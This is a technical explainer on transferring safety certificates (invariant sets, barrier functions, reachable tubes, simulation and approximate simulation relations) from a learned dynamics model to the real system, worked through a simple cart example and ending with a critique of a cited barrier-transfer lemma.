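# Simulation relations and robust uncertainty sets for transferring safety certificates from a learned model to the real environment

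## What a safety certificate on a model leaves unproved

A safety certificate is a mathematical object that proves a system will never do some specified harmful thing, such as a robot arm hitting the person beside it or a reactor overheating. Engineers compute certificates from equations that describe how the system changes over time. For many systems nobody has those equations, so engineers estimate them from recorded data and compute the certificate from the estimate, which is called the learned model. A proof about the learned model can be correct and still not show that the real environment, whose dynamics nobody knows in full, is safe. That also depends on how far the two differ and on whether the proof allowed for the difference.

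*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mismatch between an identified model and the true dynamics remains difficult to quantify, and that methods for estimating nonlinear systems are much less developed than those for linear ones. Simulation relations and robust uncertainty sets are two ways to transfer a safety proof from the model to the real system despite this difficulty.

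### States, inputs and policies

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that determines what can happen next, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The input u is what the controller chooses, such as steering and throttle. In a deterministic discrete-time system, each pair (x, u) leads to one next state, x' = f(x, u), and the function f is called the dynamics. A policy π is a rule that chooses the input based on the state. The model error at (x, u) is the true next state minus the next state the model predicts.

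Most of what follows uses one small example. Let x be a cart's signed distance from the centre of its lane, and let the learned model be x' = 0.8x + u, where u is the input and x' is the distance one step later. With no input, the cart moves a fifth of the way back to the centre at each step. The cart is safe when |x| ≤ 1. A task controller, perhaps an unverified neural network, chooses the inputs, and a limiter keeps them within |u| ≤ 0.2.

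Wind, sensor noise and other people's behaviour often make the next state random. The usual model is then a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability P(s, a, s') of moving from state s to state s' under action a. Pure safety questions don't need the reward function. Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. A deterministic system with finitely many states is the special case in which each action in each state leads to one next state with probability 1.

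### What "safe" can mean

The simplest safety property is never entering a bad set of states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts with the set C of acceptable states and calls a subset S safe if, from every state in S, some sequence of inputs keeps the system in S at all later steps. S is often smaller than C. In the paper's example of a car on a race track, S excludes more of the area near the track's edge as speed rises, because a fast car can still be on the track but already unable to stop or turn in time.

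A second property is reaching a goal while avoiding a bad set, as when a vehicle must get to its destination without touching an obstacle. A vehicle that stands still can satisfy the first property but not this one.

For random systems, both properties have a weaker form, which requires them to hold with at least a given probability. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) defines probabilistic safety as the probability that the state stays in the safe set for the next H steps from the worst starting state. The finite horizon matters because, if Gaussian noise hits a system at every step, a large enough shock eventually arrives, and the probability of staying inside a bounded safe set forever is zero.

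### Four kinds of certificate

An invariant set is a set that the system cannot leave. Under a policy π the condition is

f(x, π(x)) ∈ S for every x ∈ S.

If S is invariant and contains the starting state but no bad state, then by induction the model never reaches a bad state. For the cart model, |0.8x + u| ≤ 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.2, so [−1, 1] is invariant. This holds for every input within the limit, so it doesn't depend on the task controller's objective.

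A barrier function h packs the same idea into a single number that is nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) has the condition in a simple form: in every safe state some input must satisfy

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

As long as the controller applies such inputs, h loses at most a fixed fraction of its value per step and never turns negative. For the cart, h(x) = 1 − |x| and γ = 0.2, and again every permitted input satisfies the inequality. The condition is useful in practice because software can check each proposed input before applying it and override any that fail. Engineers call this a safety filter. The condition is typically sufficient but not necessary for safety, so, as Samari and colleagues point out, failing to find a barrier function proves nothing about the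 system.

A reachable tube is a sequence of sets X₀, X₁, …, X_T in which each set contains every state that the system can reach from the one before it. With O for the bad set, the certificate is

X_t ∩ O = ∅ for every t ≤ T.

From x = 0, the cart model's tube is the interval from −(1 − 0.8^t) to 1 − 0.8^t, which widens towards ±1 but never reaches it. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tubes to check short fixed action sequences, like those that learned robot policies produce, before the robot executes them.

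A probability bound is the certificate for random systems. In principle one can compute the probability of safety exactly by working backwards from the last step, but Laurenti and Lahijanian note that with a continuous state this means solving uncountably many optimisation problems. Their cheaper route uses a function B that is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 on the bad set. Let η be the largest value of B on the starting states, and c ≥ 0 a bound on how much B can rise in expectation in one step from a safe state. Then

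P(safe for H steps) ≥ 1 − (η + cH).

The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. For a state that wanders with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, starts within 0.25 of zero and must stay in [−1, 1] for ten steps, a fourth-degree polynomial gives a bound of 0.8275. A function that equals 1 on the bad set and 0 elsewhere gives a bound of 0, because a state at the edge has about an even chance of leaving and c has to cover that worst case.

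### An error of 0.05

Now suppose the true cart follows x' = 0.85x + u. The model error is then 0.05x, which never exceeds 0.05 in size inside the safe set, so most people would call the model good.

If the input is held at 0.2, which the certificate permits, the true cart moves toward 0.2/0.15, or about 1.33. Starting from the centre, it reaches 0.97 after eight steps and 1.02 after nine, where the model predicts 0.87. Starting from x = 1, it leaves the invariant set after one step, so the set is not invariant for the true cart. The barrier function also fails, dropping from 0 to −0.05 on that step. The tube fails earlier: the true cart can leave it at the second step (0.37 against a predicted limit of 0.36), long before anything unsafe happens.

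The proof leaves no margin for error in the model, because at the edge of the interval 0.8 + 0.2 equals exactly 1. Designers tend to end up in this position because they want the largest safe set and the widest range of inputs they can justify. Wang and colleagues found a related problem in a race-car study, where the error was in the learned certificate itself. One of their methods approximates the largest possible safe set very tightly, and they warn that small fluctuations in the network's weights can then produce badly wrong "safe" verdicts. One training run had a safety rate of 94%, while the others with the same set-up had 100%.

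Tightening the input limit to |u| ≤ 0.15 allows for the model's error. Any system within 0.05 of the model then satisfies |x'| ≤ 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1, so [−1, 1] is invariant again. The error bound only has to hold inside the safe set, because a state that starts there never leaves. The tighter limit removes a quarter of the input range. The true cart needs the full reduction, since a steady input of 0.15 drives it towards exactly 1. Had the truth been x' = 0.75x + u, which is just as close to the model, inputs up to 0.25 would have been safe and the restriction unnecessary. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how prediction errors can make safety filters built on neural networks that predict the future too cautious or, worse, overconfident in unsafe regions.

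One could also keep the inputs and accept a larger set. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) contains a theorem of this sort. If h changes by at most L times the distance moved and the one-step error is at most e, the true system stays in the set where h ≥ −Le/γ. (*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) restates the continuous-time version and treats the slack as a disturbance acting on safety.) For the cart, L = 1, e = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, which gives |x| ≤ 1.25, but the true cart reaches 1.33. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds only if the error bound is also valid on the enlarged set, and at x = 1.25 the error is already 0.0625.

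The guarantee for the real environment therefore depends on the 0.05, which data alone cannot establish. Huang and colleagues prove that if nothing restricts the model error away from the measured points, a sound method must either leave a plan that enters a region without data uncertified or return a tube of unlimited width. Ruling out both outcomes requires an assumption from outside the data, such as a limit on how quickly the error can change from place to place.

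### Transitions the data never showed

A learned MDP can miss a transition altogether, an error that no small number captures. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies certificates that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1, when the analyst can only sample the MDP. Its counterexample has three states. The process stays in the middle state with probability 1 − ε and moves to the target with probability ε. Until that move is observed, the data look the same as if the middle state were a trap, so they cannot support a correct certificate. If the process always starts by entering the middle state, a method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ needs at least log δ / log(1 − ε) samples. For δ = 0.05, that is about 3,000 samples when ε is one in a thousand and about three million when it is one in a million. Since ε is unknown,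 no sample budget that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP can be enough.

For safety, the worrying case is the one where a hazard replaces the target. If the fatal transition never appears in the data, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero. The analyst can then prove that the model is safe with certainty, even though the fatal transition can occur in the real environment.

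Akshay and colleagues also show that the obstacle disappears if a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability is known. Certificates from a sufficiently accurate learned model then hold on the true MDP. In their experiments the accuracy requirement was conservative, and certificates often stayed valid when the model did not meet it.

### Probability is not confidence

Three claims sound similar but mean different things: that every behaviour of the system is safe, that the system is safe with probability p over its own randomness, and that the certificate is correct with confidence 1 − β over the training data.

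The repaired cart satisfies the first kind of statement, because no permitted input and no error up to 0.05 takes it out of its lane. Now add a gust that strikes with probability 0.001 at each step and shifts the cart by 0.3. The first statement is no longer true, but the second kind can still be made, since the chance of no gust in 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The general bound is close to this. Taking B as 1 on the bad set and 0 elsewhere gives η = 0 and c = 0.001, so the probability of staying safe is at least 0.90. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observe in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* that conditions covering every possible disturbance, as the first kind of statement requires, can be so conservative that no certificate exists.

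The third statement is about the method that produced the 0.05. Suppose that it returns a valid bound for 95% of the data sets it might have received. Wu and colleagues write such a guarantee with one probability inside another:

P_data[ if the procedure accepts, then P_disturbance(safe for k steps) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where their δ plays the part of β. The inner probability concerns the disturbances of a future run. The outer one concerns a draw that is already over. Imagine a thousand carts relying on the same certificate. If the error bound is valid, gusts push fewer than a hundred of them, on average, out of their lanes in 100 steps. If the data set was one of the unlucky 5%, the guarantee lapses for all thousand at once, and running them again does not redraw the data.

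Lowering the bound on the failure rate takes far more simulated runs than raising the confidence in that bound. Wang and colleagues give a test that uses runs from randomly drawn starting states. If none of N runs fails, the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. For ε = 0.01, 299 runs without a failure give 95% confidence, and 2,292 give a β of one in ten billion. Cutting ε to 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes almost 30,000. Because high confidence takes relatively few extra runs, it is not very impressive on its own. If the runs take place on the learned model, the confidence applies only to that model.

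Here the inner probability is over starting states, though it is easily misread as being over disturbances. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) bounds the two separately. With confidence 1 − δ over the sample, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of states, the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − α₂ over the disturbance. The sample size in its theorem grows as 1/(α₁α₂), so reducing both α₁ and α₂ from 10% to 1% takes a hundred times as much data.

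A simulation relation adds to the certificate a proof that every step of the true system has a matching step in the model. Where the match is only approximate, *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) shrinks the safe set by a margin that covers the mismatch. An uncertainty set adds to the model the other systems that might be the true one, and the certificate counts only if it holds for the worst of them.

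## Simulation relations and which properties they preserve

Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, defined simulation as a relation between programs that ignores how they order their steps and represent their data. Two programs that simulate each other carry out roughly the same algorithm. Park (1981), in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, adapted the idea to finite automata, which read a string of symbols and accept or reject it.

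Park's definition relates the states of an automaton M to those of an automaton M′. The start states must be related, and any state of M′ related to an accepting state of M must also accept. If M can move from s₁ to s₂ on reading some symbol, then from any state related to s₁, M′ must be able to read the same symbol and reach a state related to s₂. Park proves by induction on string length that M′ then accepts every string M accepts. He writes that M simulates M′, but in current usage M′ simulates M, because M′ matches M's moves.

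The version for control systems, as given by Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015), in *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis*, replaces acceptance with an output that an observer can see. Write x for a state of the true system and z for a state of the abstraction, which is a simpler model whose states stand for sets of true states. A set R of pairs (x, z) is a simulation relation from the true system to the abstraction if

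1. every initial x has an initial z with (x, z) ∈ R;
2. whenever (x, z) ∈ R, x and z have the same output;
3. whenever (x, z) ∈ R and the true system can step from x to x′, the abstraction can step from z to some z′ with (x′, z′) ∈ R.

For a safety proof, the output only has to show whether the state is bad.

### Why safety carries over

Suppose R is such a relation and no run of the abstraction reaches a bad state. Let x₀, x₁, …, x_T be any run of the true system. By condition 1, some initial abstract state z₀ is related to x₀. If z_t is related to x_t, then by condition 3 the abstraction can step from z_t to some z_{t+1} related to x_{t+1}. By induction, the abstraction has a run z₀, …, z_T in which each z_t is related to x_t. None of the z_t is bad, and x_t has the same output as z_t, so none of the x_t is bad either.

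The argument requires condition 3 to hold for every step the true system can take. A single unmatched step breaks the induction, even if the two systems are close on average.

### The cart in four cells

The cart shows how easily a good model can miss a transition of the true system. The abstraction divides the cart's positions into a left cell [−1, −0.5), a middle cell [−0.5, 0.5], a right cell (0.5, 1] and "outside", and the relation pairs each position with the cell that contains it. The input is fixed at 0.2. The learned model x′ = 0.8x + u maps each cell to an interval, and the abstraction has a transition from that cell to every cell the interval intersects. The table compares these transitions with those of the true system x′ = 0.85x + u.

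| From | Learned model | True system | Model widened by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | [−0.6, −0.2): left, middle | [−0.65, −0.225): left, middle | [−0.65, −0.15): left, middle |
| middle | [−0.2, 0.6]: middle, right | [−0.225, 0.625]: middle, right | [−0.25, 0.65]: middle, right |
| right | (0.6, 1]: right | (0.625, 1.05]: right, outside | (0.55, 1.05]: right, outside |

In the learned model, a cart in the right cell stays there forever, so the abstraction is safe. But the real cart leaves the lane from any position beyond about 0.94. The abstraction has no transition to match that step, so condition 3 fails and the safety proof doesn't transfer.

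Widening each interval by 0.05 at both ends fixes this. Inside the lane, the true next position is never more than 0.05 from the predicted one, so the widened interval always contains it and every true step has a match in the abstraction. The bound doesn't cover positions outside the lane, so "outside" gets a transition to every cell. These transitions don't affect safety proofs. The abstraction now correctly shows that a steady input of 0.2 is unsafe.

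The widened abstraction also allows runs that the true cart cannot make. It can go from the middle cell to "outside" in two steps, while the true cart needs six even from the edge of the middle cell. If the true system were x′ = 0.75x + u, the cart would settle at 0.8 and the transition to "outside" would be a false alarm. Smaller cells remove some of these extra runs but add states.

### A model that the true system can imitate

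Safety may not transfer if the relation is reversed, so that the true system matches the abstraction's transitions. Suppose the abstraction has one state, the middle cell, and one transition from that state to itself. The true cart can match this transition because u = 0 takes any position in the middle cell to another position in that cell. The abstraction is safe, but the limiter also permits u = 0.2, which eventually takes the true cart out of its lane.

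A simulation relation in this direction proves that the true system has at least one safe run. This can easily happen with a learned model. If the model contains only recorded behaviour, the true system can do everything the model can, and possibly much more.

### Properties of all runs and properties of some

In the original direction, every true run has an abstract run with the same outputs, so any property of outputs that holds for all abstract runs also holds for all true runs. One example is that the cart never spends more than five steps in a row in the right cell. Properties such as "the cart eventually reaches the middle" also require that some step is possible from every state, which Haesaert and colleagues assume throughout. Otherwise a true run could match the first part of an abstract run and then stop before reaching the middle.

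Properties that begin with "some run" don't transfer from the abstraction to the true system, because that run may use transitions that only the abstraction has. Properties that mix "every" and "some" don't transfer either. An example is the property that from every position the cart can reach, some sequence of steps leads back to the middle. In the abstraction, that sequence may include a transition that the true system lacks.

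Mixed properties need a bisimulation, a single relation R under which each system can match every step of the other from every related pair. Two separate simulations, one in each direction, aren't enough. Bisimilar systems agree on all such branching properties. No bisimulation exists between the learned and the true cart, because with |u| ≤ 0.2 one of them can leave the lane and the other can't. In general, a proof that deliberately overestimates what the true system can do can't rely on bisimulation, but safety doesn't require it.

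Simulation is stricter than safety requires, since it would be enough for every true output sequence to occur in the abstraction. Park shows that the two requirements coincide when the matching automaton is deterministic. In general they differ, and simulation is preferred because it is faster to check. For finite systems, simulation can be checked in time polynomial in their size, by starting from all pairs with equal outputs and deleting those that violate condition 3 until nothing changes. Checking containment of output sequences is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

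### When the environment also makes choices

So far the safety proof covered every permitted input, but a designer often wants to compute a controller on the abstraction and run it on the true system. The "wrong" direction, in which the true system simulates the abstraction, now looks useful, because a controller needs only one safe run that it can bring about. Haesaert and colleagues note that this works for deterministic systems, since every sequence of abstract inputs then has a corresponding sequence of true inputs with the same observed behaviour.

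Plain simulation fails when there is wind, because it requires only that a matching step exist, not that the controller can guarantee it. Suppose a gust may shift the cart by 0.6 at any step, and take an abstraction with one state, the right cell, and a transition back to itself. The true cart can match that transition by staying in the right cell with u = 0.1 and no gust. But the controller doesn't choose whether the gust comes, and since the cell is only 0.5 wide, no input keeps the cart in it both with and without the gust.

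Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, separated the two kinds of choice. For a controller and its environment, their alternating simulation replaces condition 3 with a condition on each related pair (x, z):

for every abstract input a there is a true input u such that, for every x′ the true system may reach from x under u, there is a z′ the abstraction may reach from z under a, with (x′, z′) ∈ R.

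The relation can be described as a game between an antagonist, who tries to break it, and a protagonist, who defends it. The antagonist picks an abstract input, the protagonist answers with a true input, the antagonist chooses the environment's move in the true system, and the protagonist picks the matching abstract successor. The relation holds if the protagonist can keep responding forever. The two directions of plain simulation are the extreme cases. If the environment makes all the choices, the abstraction has to match the true system, and if the controller makes them all, the true system has to match the abstraction.

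Alur and colleagues prove that if the controller can enforce a property in the abstraction against every move of the environment, it can also enforce it in the true system. This holds for every property expressible in their logic of what a player can enforce, not just safety. Checking the relation on finite systems still takes polynomial time, while the corresponding check on sets of output sequences is EXPTIME-complete.

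The definition also tells an engineer how to run the abstract controller on the true system. The refined controller keeps track of an abstract state z alongside the true state x. At each step

1. the abstract controller chooses an input a for z;
2. the relation supplies a true input u that matches a at x;
3. the true system moves to some x′, which the controller measures;
4. the controller looks up an abstract successor z′ related to x′ and continues from there.

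The same induction as before shows that the sequence of z's is a run of the abstraction under its own controller, so whatever that controller guarantees also holds for the true run.

### What the controller has to know

Steps 2 and 4 can be hard to implement. In step 2, the correct input may depend on the exact position. If we reduce the gust to 0.3 and keep the abstraction that stays in the right cell, an alternating simulation now exists, but a cart at x = 1 must apply an input of −0.15 or below, and a cart at 0.52 must apply one above 0.05. A sensor that reports only the cell doesn't give the controller enough information to choose between these inputs. In step 4, the controller has to consult the abstraction while it runs, and abstractions can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

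Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, show with small examples that both problems are intrinsic to alternating simulation, whatever refinement technique the engineer uses. Their feedback refinement relation avoids them with two stricter conditions. For every related pair (x, z),

1. each input that the abstraction allows at z is also possible at x;
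2. for each such input u, every abstract state related to any true successor of x under u is a successor of z under u.

The same u therefore appears on both sides and needs no translation. Since every related abstract state counts as a successor, the controller does not need to store which one it was following. It measures the cell, looks up an input in a table and applies it. If the abstract controller meets a specification on the abstraction, the sensor and table together meet the corresponding specification on the true system. The specification can be any requirement on sequences of inputs and states. Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse, that if every abstract controller carries over in this simple way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation.

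When the abstract states are cells, the construction in the table above applies. For each input, it adds a transition from each cell to every cell that intersects the set of possible successors. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) bases its safety controllers on the same relation between a state and the cell that contains it.

For the cart without gusts, suppose the inputs are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The widened abstraction rules out only 0.2 in the right cell and −0.2 in the left cell. This gives a better controller than the uniform limit |u| ≤ 0.15 that repaired the invariant set earlier, because it keeps the full range of inputs in the middle cell and for steering back towards it. If the designer splits the right cell at 0.75, the input 0.2 is also allowed up to that point. With the 0.3 gust, the table no longer guarantees that the cart stays in the right cell.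 A controller that follows it can still keep the true cart in its lane, since an input of −0.2 takes every position in the right cell to between 0.22 and 0.95, with or without the gust.

If the position sensor can be off by 0.02, a cart at 0.49 may appear to be in the right cell, so the relation has to pair that position with both cells, and the inputs in the table for both must be safe there. A relation that assigns each position to exactly one cell can't allow for any measurement error. Treating the error as one more disturbance in the dynamics can also fail. Reissig and colleagues give a four-state example in which a controller designed that way passes its check and then fails on the true system.

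### Learning the abstraction from data

In the cart example a single number, 0.05, covered the model error everywhere. Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues, in *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022), replace it with a bound that varies from state to state and tightens as data arrive. Their system is

x′ = f(x, u) + d(x) + v,

where f is known, v is noise of bounded size and d is the unknown part. Since d depends on the state alone, the method doesn't cover an unknown error in how the system responds to its inputs.

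The method estimates d by Gaussian process regression, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every state, with less uncertainty near the data. The user chooses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. The kernel determines a space of functions with a norm that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. To turn the uncertainty into a guaranteed interval, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that each component of d belongs to this space and that the user knows an upper bound B on its norm. Under this smoothness assumption, the interval contains the true value with certainty, not just with high probability.

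The abstract states are points on a grid. For each grid point and input, the abstraction has a transition to every grid point within a range around the prediction. The range covers the interval for d, the noise, the grid spacing and the amount by which f and d can change between a grid point and the states it represents. The resulting relation is an alternating simulation that allows a small distance between related states. Because the method intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, more data can only remove transitions.

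An elimination algorithm computes a safety controller. It starts with all grid points far enough inside the safe set and repeatedly deletes every point at which no input keeps all successors among the remaining points, until no more points qualify for deletion. At any true state close to a surviving grid point, the controller may apply any input that keeps all of that point's successors in the surviving set. Rerunning the elimination with new data never shrinks the surviving set, because the data only remove transitions.

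This makes it possible to collect data safely. The user must supply an initial safety controller, perhaps from an expert. After collecting a first batch of data, the procedure builds the abstraction and computes a new safety controller. In later rounds, it picks the input whose predicted next state is most uncertain from those this controller allows. It stops when the safe region no longer grows, though more data might still enlarge the region. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe set during exploration and that the procedure ends after finitely many rounds.

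They tested the method on a simulated adaptive cruise control system in which one car follows another. The state consists of the two speeds and the gap between the cars. The air drag on the following car is unknown, and the leading car's acceleration is treated as bounded noise. The procedure stopped after ten rounds of 30 measurements each, and the simulated car stayed within its limits throughout. For comparison, they built an abstraction without learning, which allowed the drag to take any value in a fixed range. The learned abstraction gave a larger safe region only after the sixth round. The comparison was fairly demanding because the fixed range ran exactly from the minimum to the maximum of the true drag.

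Rebuilding the whole abstraction in each round is slow, so a variant of the method left a grid point's transitions unchanged once its uncertainty fell below a threshold. This cut the computing time considerably but made the safe region smaller. The same learned abstraction was then used for a second task, in which the car had to reach a target speed or a target time gap within two steps.

The guarantee depends on B. If B is too small, the intervals for d can miss the true value, and the abstraction can lack a transition that the true system has, as the right cell did before widening. If B is too large, the abstraction gains so many transitions that few grid points remain after the elimination. Hashimoto and colleagues say it is hard to find a bound that is large enough but not too conservative, and they leave this to future work, along with the effect of outliers in the data. The result by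 Huang and colleagues implies that more data alone won't remove the need for some such assumption.

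## Approximate simulation relations and safety margins

In the four-cell abstraction, related states could have equal outputs because the output showed only whether the cart was in its lane. If the output is the exact position, the outputs of the learned model and the true cart can differ after one step with the same input. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, call requiring identical outputs restrictive and not robust for systems that interact with the physical world. Their approximate simulation relations require only that the outputs stay within a distance ε of each other.

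Write h(x) for the output of a true state x and ĥ(z) for the output of a model state z. In the version for controlled systems, a set R of pairs (x, z) is an ε-approximate simulation relation if

1. every initial x has an initial z with (x, z) ∈ R;
2. whenever (x, z) ∈ R, ‖h(x) − ĥ(z)‖ ≤ ε;
3. whenever (x, z) ∈ R, for every model input a there is a true input u after which the next states are again related.

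If the next true state is uncertain, the same u must work for every possible next state, as in alternating simulation. Setting ε = 0 gives the exact relation.

### The transfer rule

Let O be the set of bad outputs, and let O_ε contain every output within ε of O. If the controlled model's output never enters O_ε, the true system's output never enters O.

To prove this, take any run of the true system. Conditions 1 and 3 imply, by induction, that there is a model run whose state is related to the true state at every step. If the true output were in O at some step, the model's output at that step would be within ε of it by condition 2, and therefore in O_ε. This is impossible because the model never enters O_ε.

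The mismatch thus reduces the space the designer can use. A gap between two obstacles that is narrower than 2ε disappears from the model's free space, even if the true system could pass through it. If the task is to reach a goal region, the model must reach a smaller region inside it, so that the true system still ends up in the goal when its state differs from the model's by up to ε.

Tolerances also add up along a chain of models. *Control refinement for DAE systems* (2017), a paper on systems that mix differential and algebraic equations, uses the fact that two successive approximate simulation relations combine into one. If a simple model is within ε₁ of a detailed simulator and the simulator is within ε₂ of the real system, then by the triangle inequality the simple model needs a margin of ε₁ + ε₂.

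### The cart with a margin

Give the model and the true cart the same input, and let e = x − z be the gap between their positions. Inside the lane, the true next position is 0.8x + u + d, where d is the model error and |d| ≤ 0.05. Subtracting the model's next position gives e′ = 0.8e + d, so

|e′| ≤ 0.8|e| + 0.05.

A gap of at most 0.25 stays at most 0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25. With ε = 0.25, the model has to stay within 0.75 of the centre. Since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, this allows inputs up to 0.15, the same limit as the direct calculation gave. The two calculations always agree when the model keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from the centre at each step and the error is at most m, because both give an input limit of 1 − ρ − m.

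The proof that |x| ≤ 1 uses the bound on d, which itself holds only while |x| ≤ 1. Induction keeps this from being circular, because the bound at one step is used only to reach a conclusion about the next. Suppose that |z| ≤ 0.75 and |e| ≤ 0.25 at step t. Then |x| ≤ 1 at step t, so the bound on d applies there, and |e| ≤ 0.25 at step t + 1. The input limit keeps |z| ≤ 0.75 at step t + 1, so |x| ≤ 1 there too. The induction can start from any x in the lane with z = 0.75x, which gives |z| ≤ 0.75 and |e| ≤ 0.25.

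With |u| ≤ 0.2, the model could use the whole lane, and the induction would fail because it would allow |x| up to 1.25, where the error bound no longer holds.

The full margin of 0.25 is needed only for long runs. If both carts start at the same place, the gap is at most 0.05 after one step, 0.09 after two and about 0.17 after five, so a certificate for a short plan can use a smaller margin.

### Simulation functions and interfaces

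For larger systems, engineers look for a function V(x, z) that measures how far apart two states are. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems*, call V a simulation function if its level sets define approximate simulation relations. In discrete time it is enough that V bounds the distance between the outputs and that, for some way of choosing the true input,

V(x′, z′) ≤ ρV(x, z) + m, with ρ < 1.

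The pairs with V ≤ m/(1 − ρ) then form an approximate simulation relation with ε = m/(1 − ρ). For the cart, V = |x − z|, ρ = 0.8 and m = 0.05.

The interface is the rule that chooses the true system's input. So far it has copied the model's input, which works because the cart drifts back to the centre on its own, so old errors fade. If the model were x′ = x + u, copying would let the gap grow by up to 0.05 per step, to as much as half the lane after 20 steps, and the interface would have to correct it.

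Correction helps the original cart too. Let the true input be

u = a − 0.2(x − z),

where a is the model's input. The gap now obeys e′ = 0.6e + d and stays within 0.125. The model can use positions up to 0.875 and inputs up to 0.175, and the true input never exceeds 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.2, which the limiter allows. More correction isn't always better. Replacing 0.2 by 0.4 shrinks the gap to 0.083, but the correction then takes up so much of the limiter's range that the model's inputs have to stay below 0.167.

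This interface depends on x, z and a, so the controller has to run the model alongside the real system. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) describes interfaces for alternating simulation that have the same dependence.

Condition 3 can also be too strict, since it requires a match for every possible model input. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) weakens the relation by defining it over a true state, a model state and a model input instead of two states. Every ordinary approximate relation yields one of these weaker relations, but the converse can fail, so the weaker notion applies to more pairs of systems.

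For linear systems, Girard and Pappas compute the simulation function V and the interface from the equations, provided that feedback can stabilise the true system. Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020), in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, call finding them for two arbitrary systems a difficult and open problem. They also note that the standard framework leaves out external disturbances, and they develop a version that includes them. Smith, Arcak and Zamani (2020), in *Approximate abstractions of control systems with an application to aggregation*, handle models that only nearly satisfy the exact conditions for an abstraction. They choose the model by optimisation and quantify the remaining error with what they call practical simulation functions.

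### Transferring a barrier function

An engineer may want to transfer only a barrier function, rather than a whole controller, and let any task controller run as long as it satisfies the barrier condition. Bousias and colleagues do this in continuous time. Their condition on the barrier function b₁ requires that, at every model state, some input keeps the rate of change of b₁ at or above −α_b(b₁), where α_b is an increasing function with α_b(0) = 0.

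Their interface F maps a true input to a model input, the reverse of the cart's interface, so that the model can follow whatever the true system does. Their simulation function V must shrink at a rate of at least α_V(V) whenever F sets the model's input.

A barrier on the true system must depend on the true state x alone, so each x needs a model state to stand in for it. The witness map Π assigns to x the model state that minimises V, in other words the closest one. The transferred barrier is

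b₂(x) = b₁(Π(x)) − φ(V(Π(x), x)),

where φ is an increasing function with φ(0) = 0. The true system counts as safe if its witness is safe by a margin that grows with the distance between them.

As the true system moves, three terms make up the rate of change of b₂:

- the barrier term, which is the rate at which b₁ would change if the model started at the witness and used the input from F;
- the simulation term, which is at least φ′(V)α_V(V), because V shrinks under the interface and the margin shrinks with it;
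- the mismatch term, which arises because the witness of a moving true state may not move exactly as the model would. Bousias and colleagues assume that its size is at most r(V), where r(0) = 0.

Their Lemma 1 combines these into

ḃ₂ ≥ −α_b(b₁(Π(x))) + φ′(V)α_V(V) − r(V).

For b₂ to be a barrier function, the gain from the simulation term has to cover both the mismatch and the extra fall that b₁ is allowed because it is larger than b₂. This leads to the condition on the margin,

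φ′(s)α_V(s) ≥ α_b(φ(s)) + r(s) for every s ≥ 0.

The condition on the margin φ involves only functions of one variable, whatever the dimensions of the two systems. If α_b(s) = c_b s, α_V(s) = c_V s and r(s) = c_r s, a linear margin φ(s) = cs works when c_V > c_b and c ≥ c_r/(c_V − c_b). The distance between the systems must therefore shrink faster than the barrier is allowed to fall, and the required margin becomes very large when the two rates are close.

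The assumption r(0) = 0 makes the method hard to apply to a learned model. If the two systems have the same state variables, the witness of x is usually x itself, where V is zero, so the mismatch must also be zero. An unknown model error violates this because the interface cannot cancel it. The cart needed a margin of 0.25 even though the model can reproduce its position exactly.

### The input that the lemma takes for granted

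The proof of Lemma 1 contains a mistake. The definition of a barrier function requires that at each model state *some* input keeps b₁ from falling too fast. The proof applies this bound to the input that F returns for every true input u. But if u pushes the true system towards an obstacle, F passes the push on to the model, and the definition does not limit how fast b₁ then falls.

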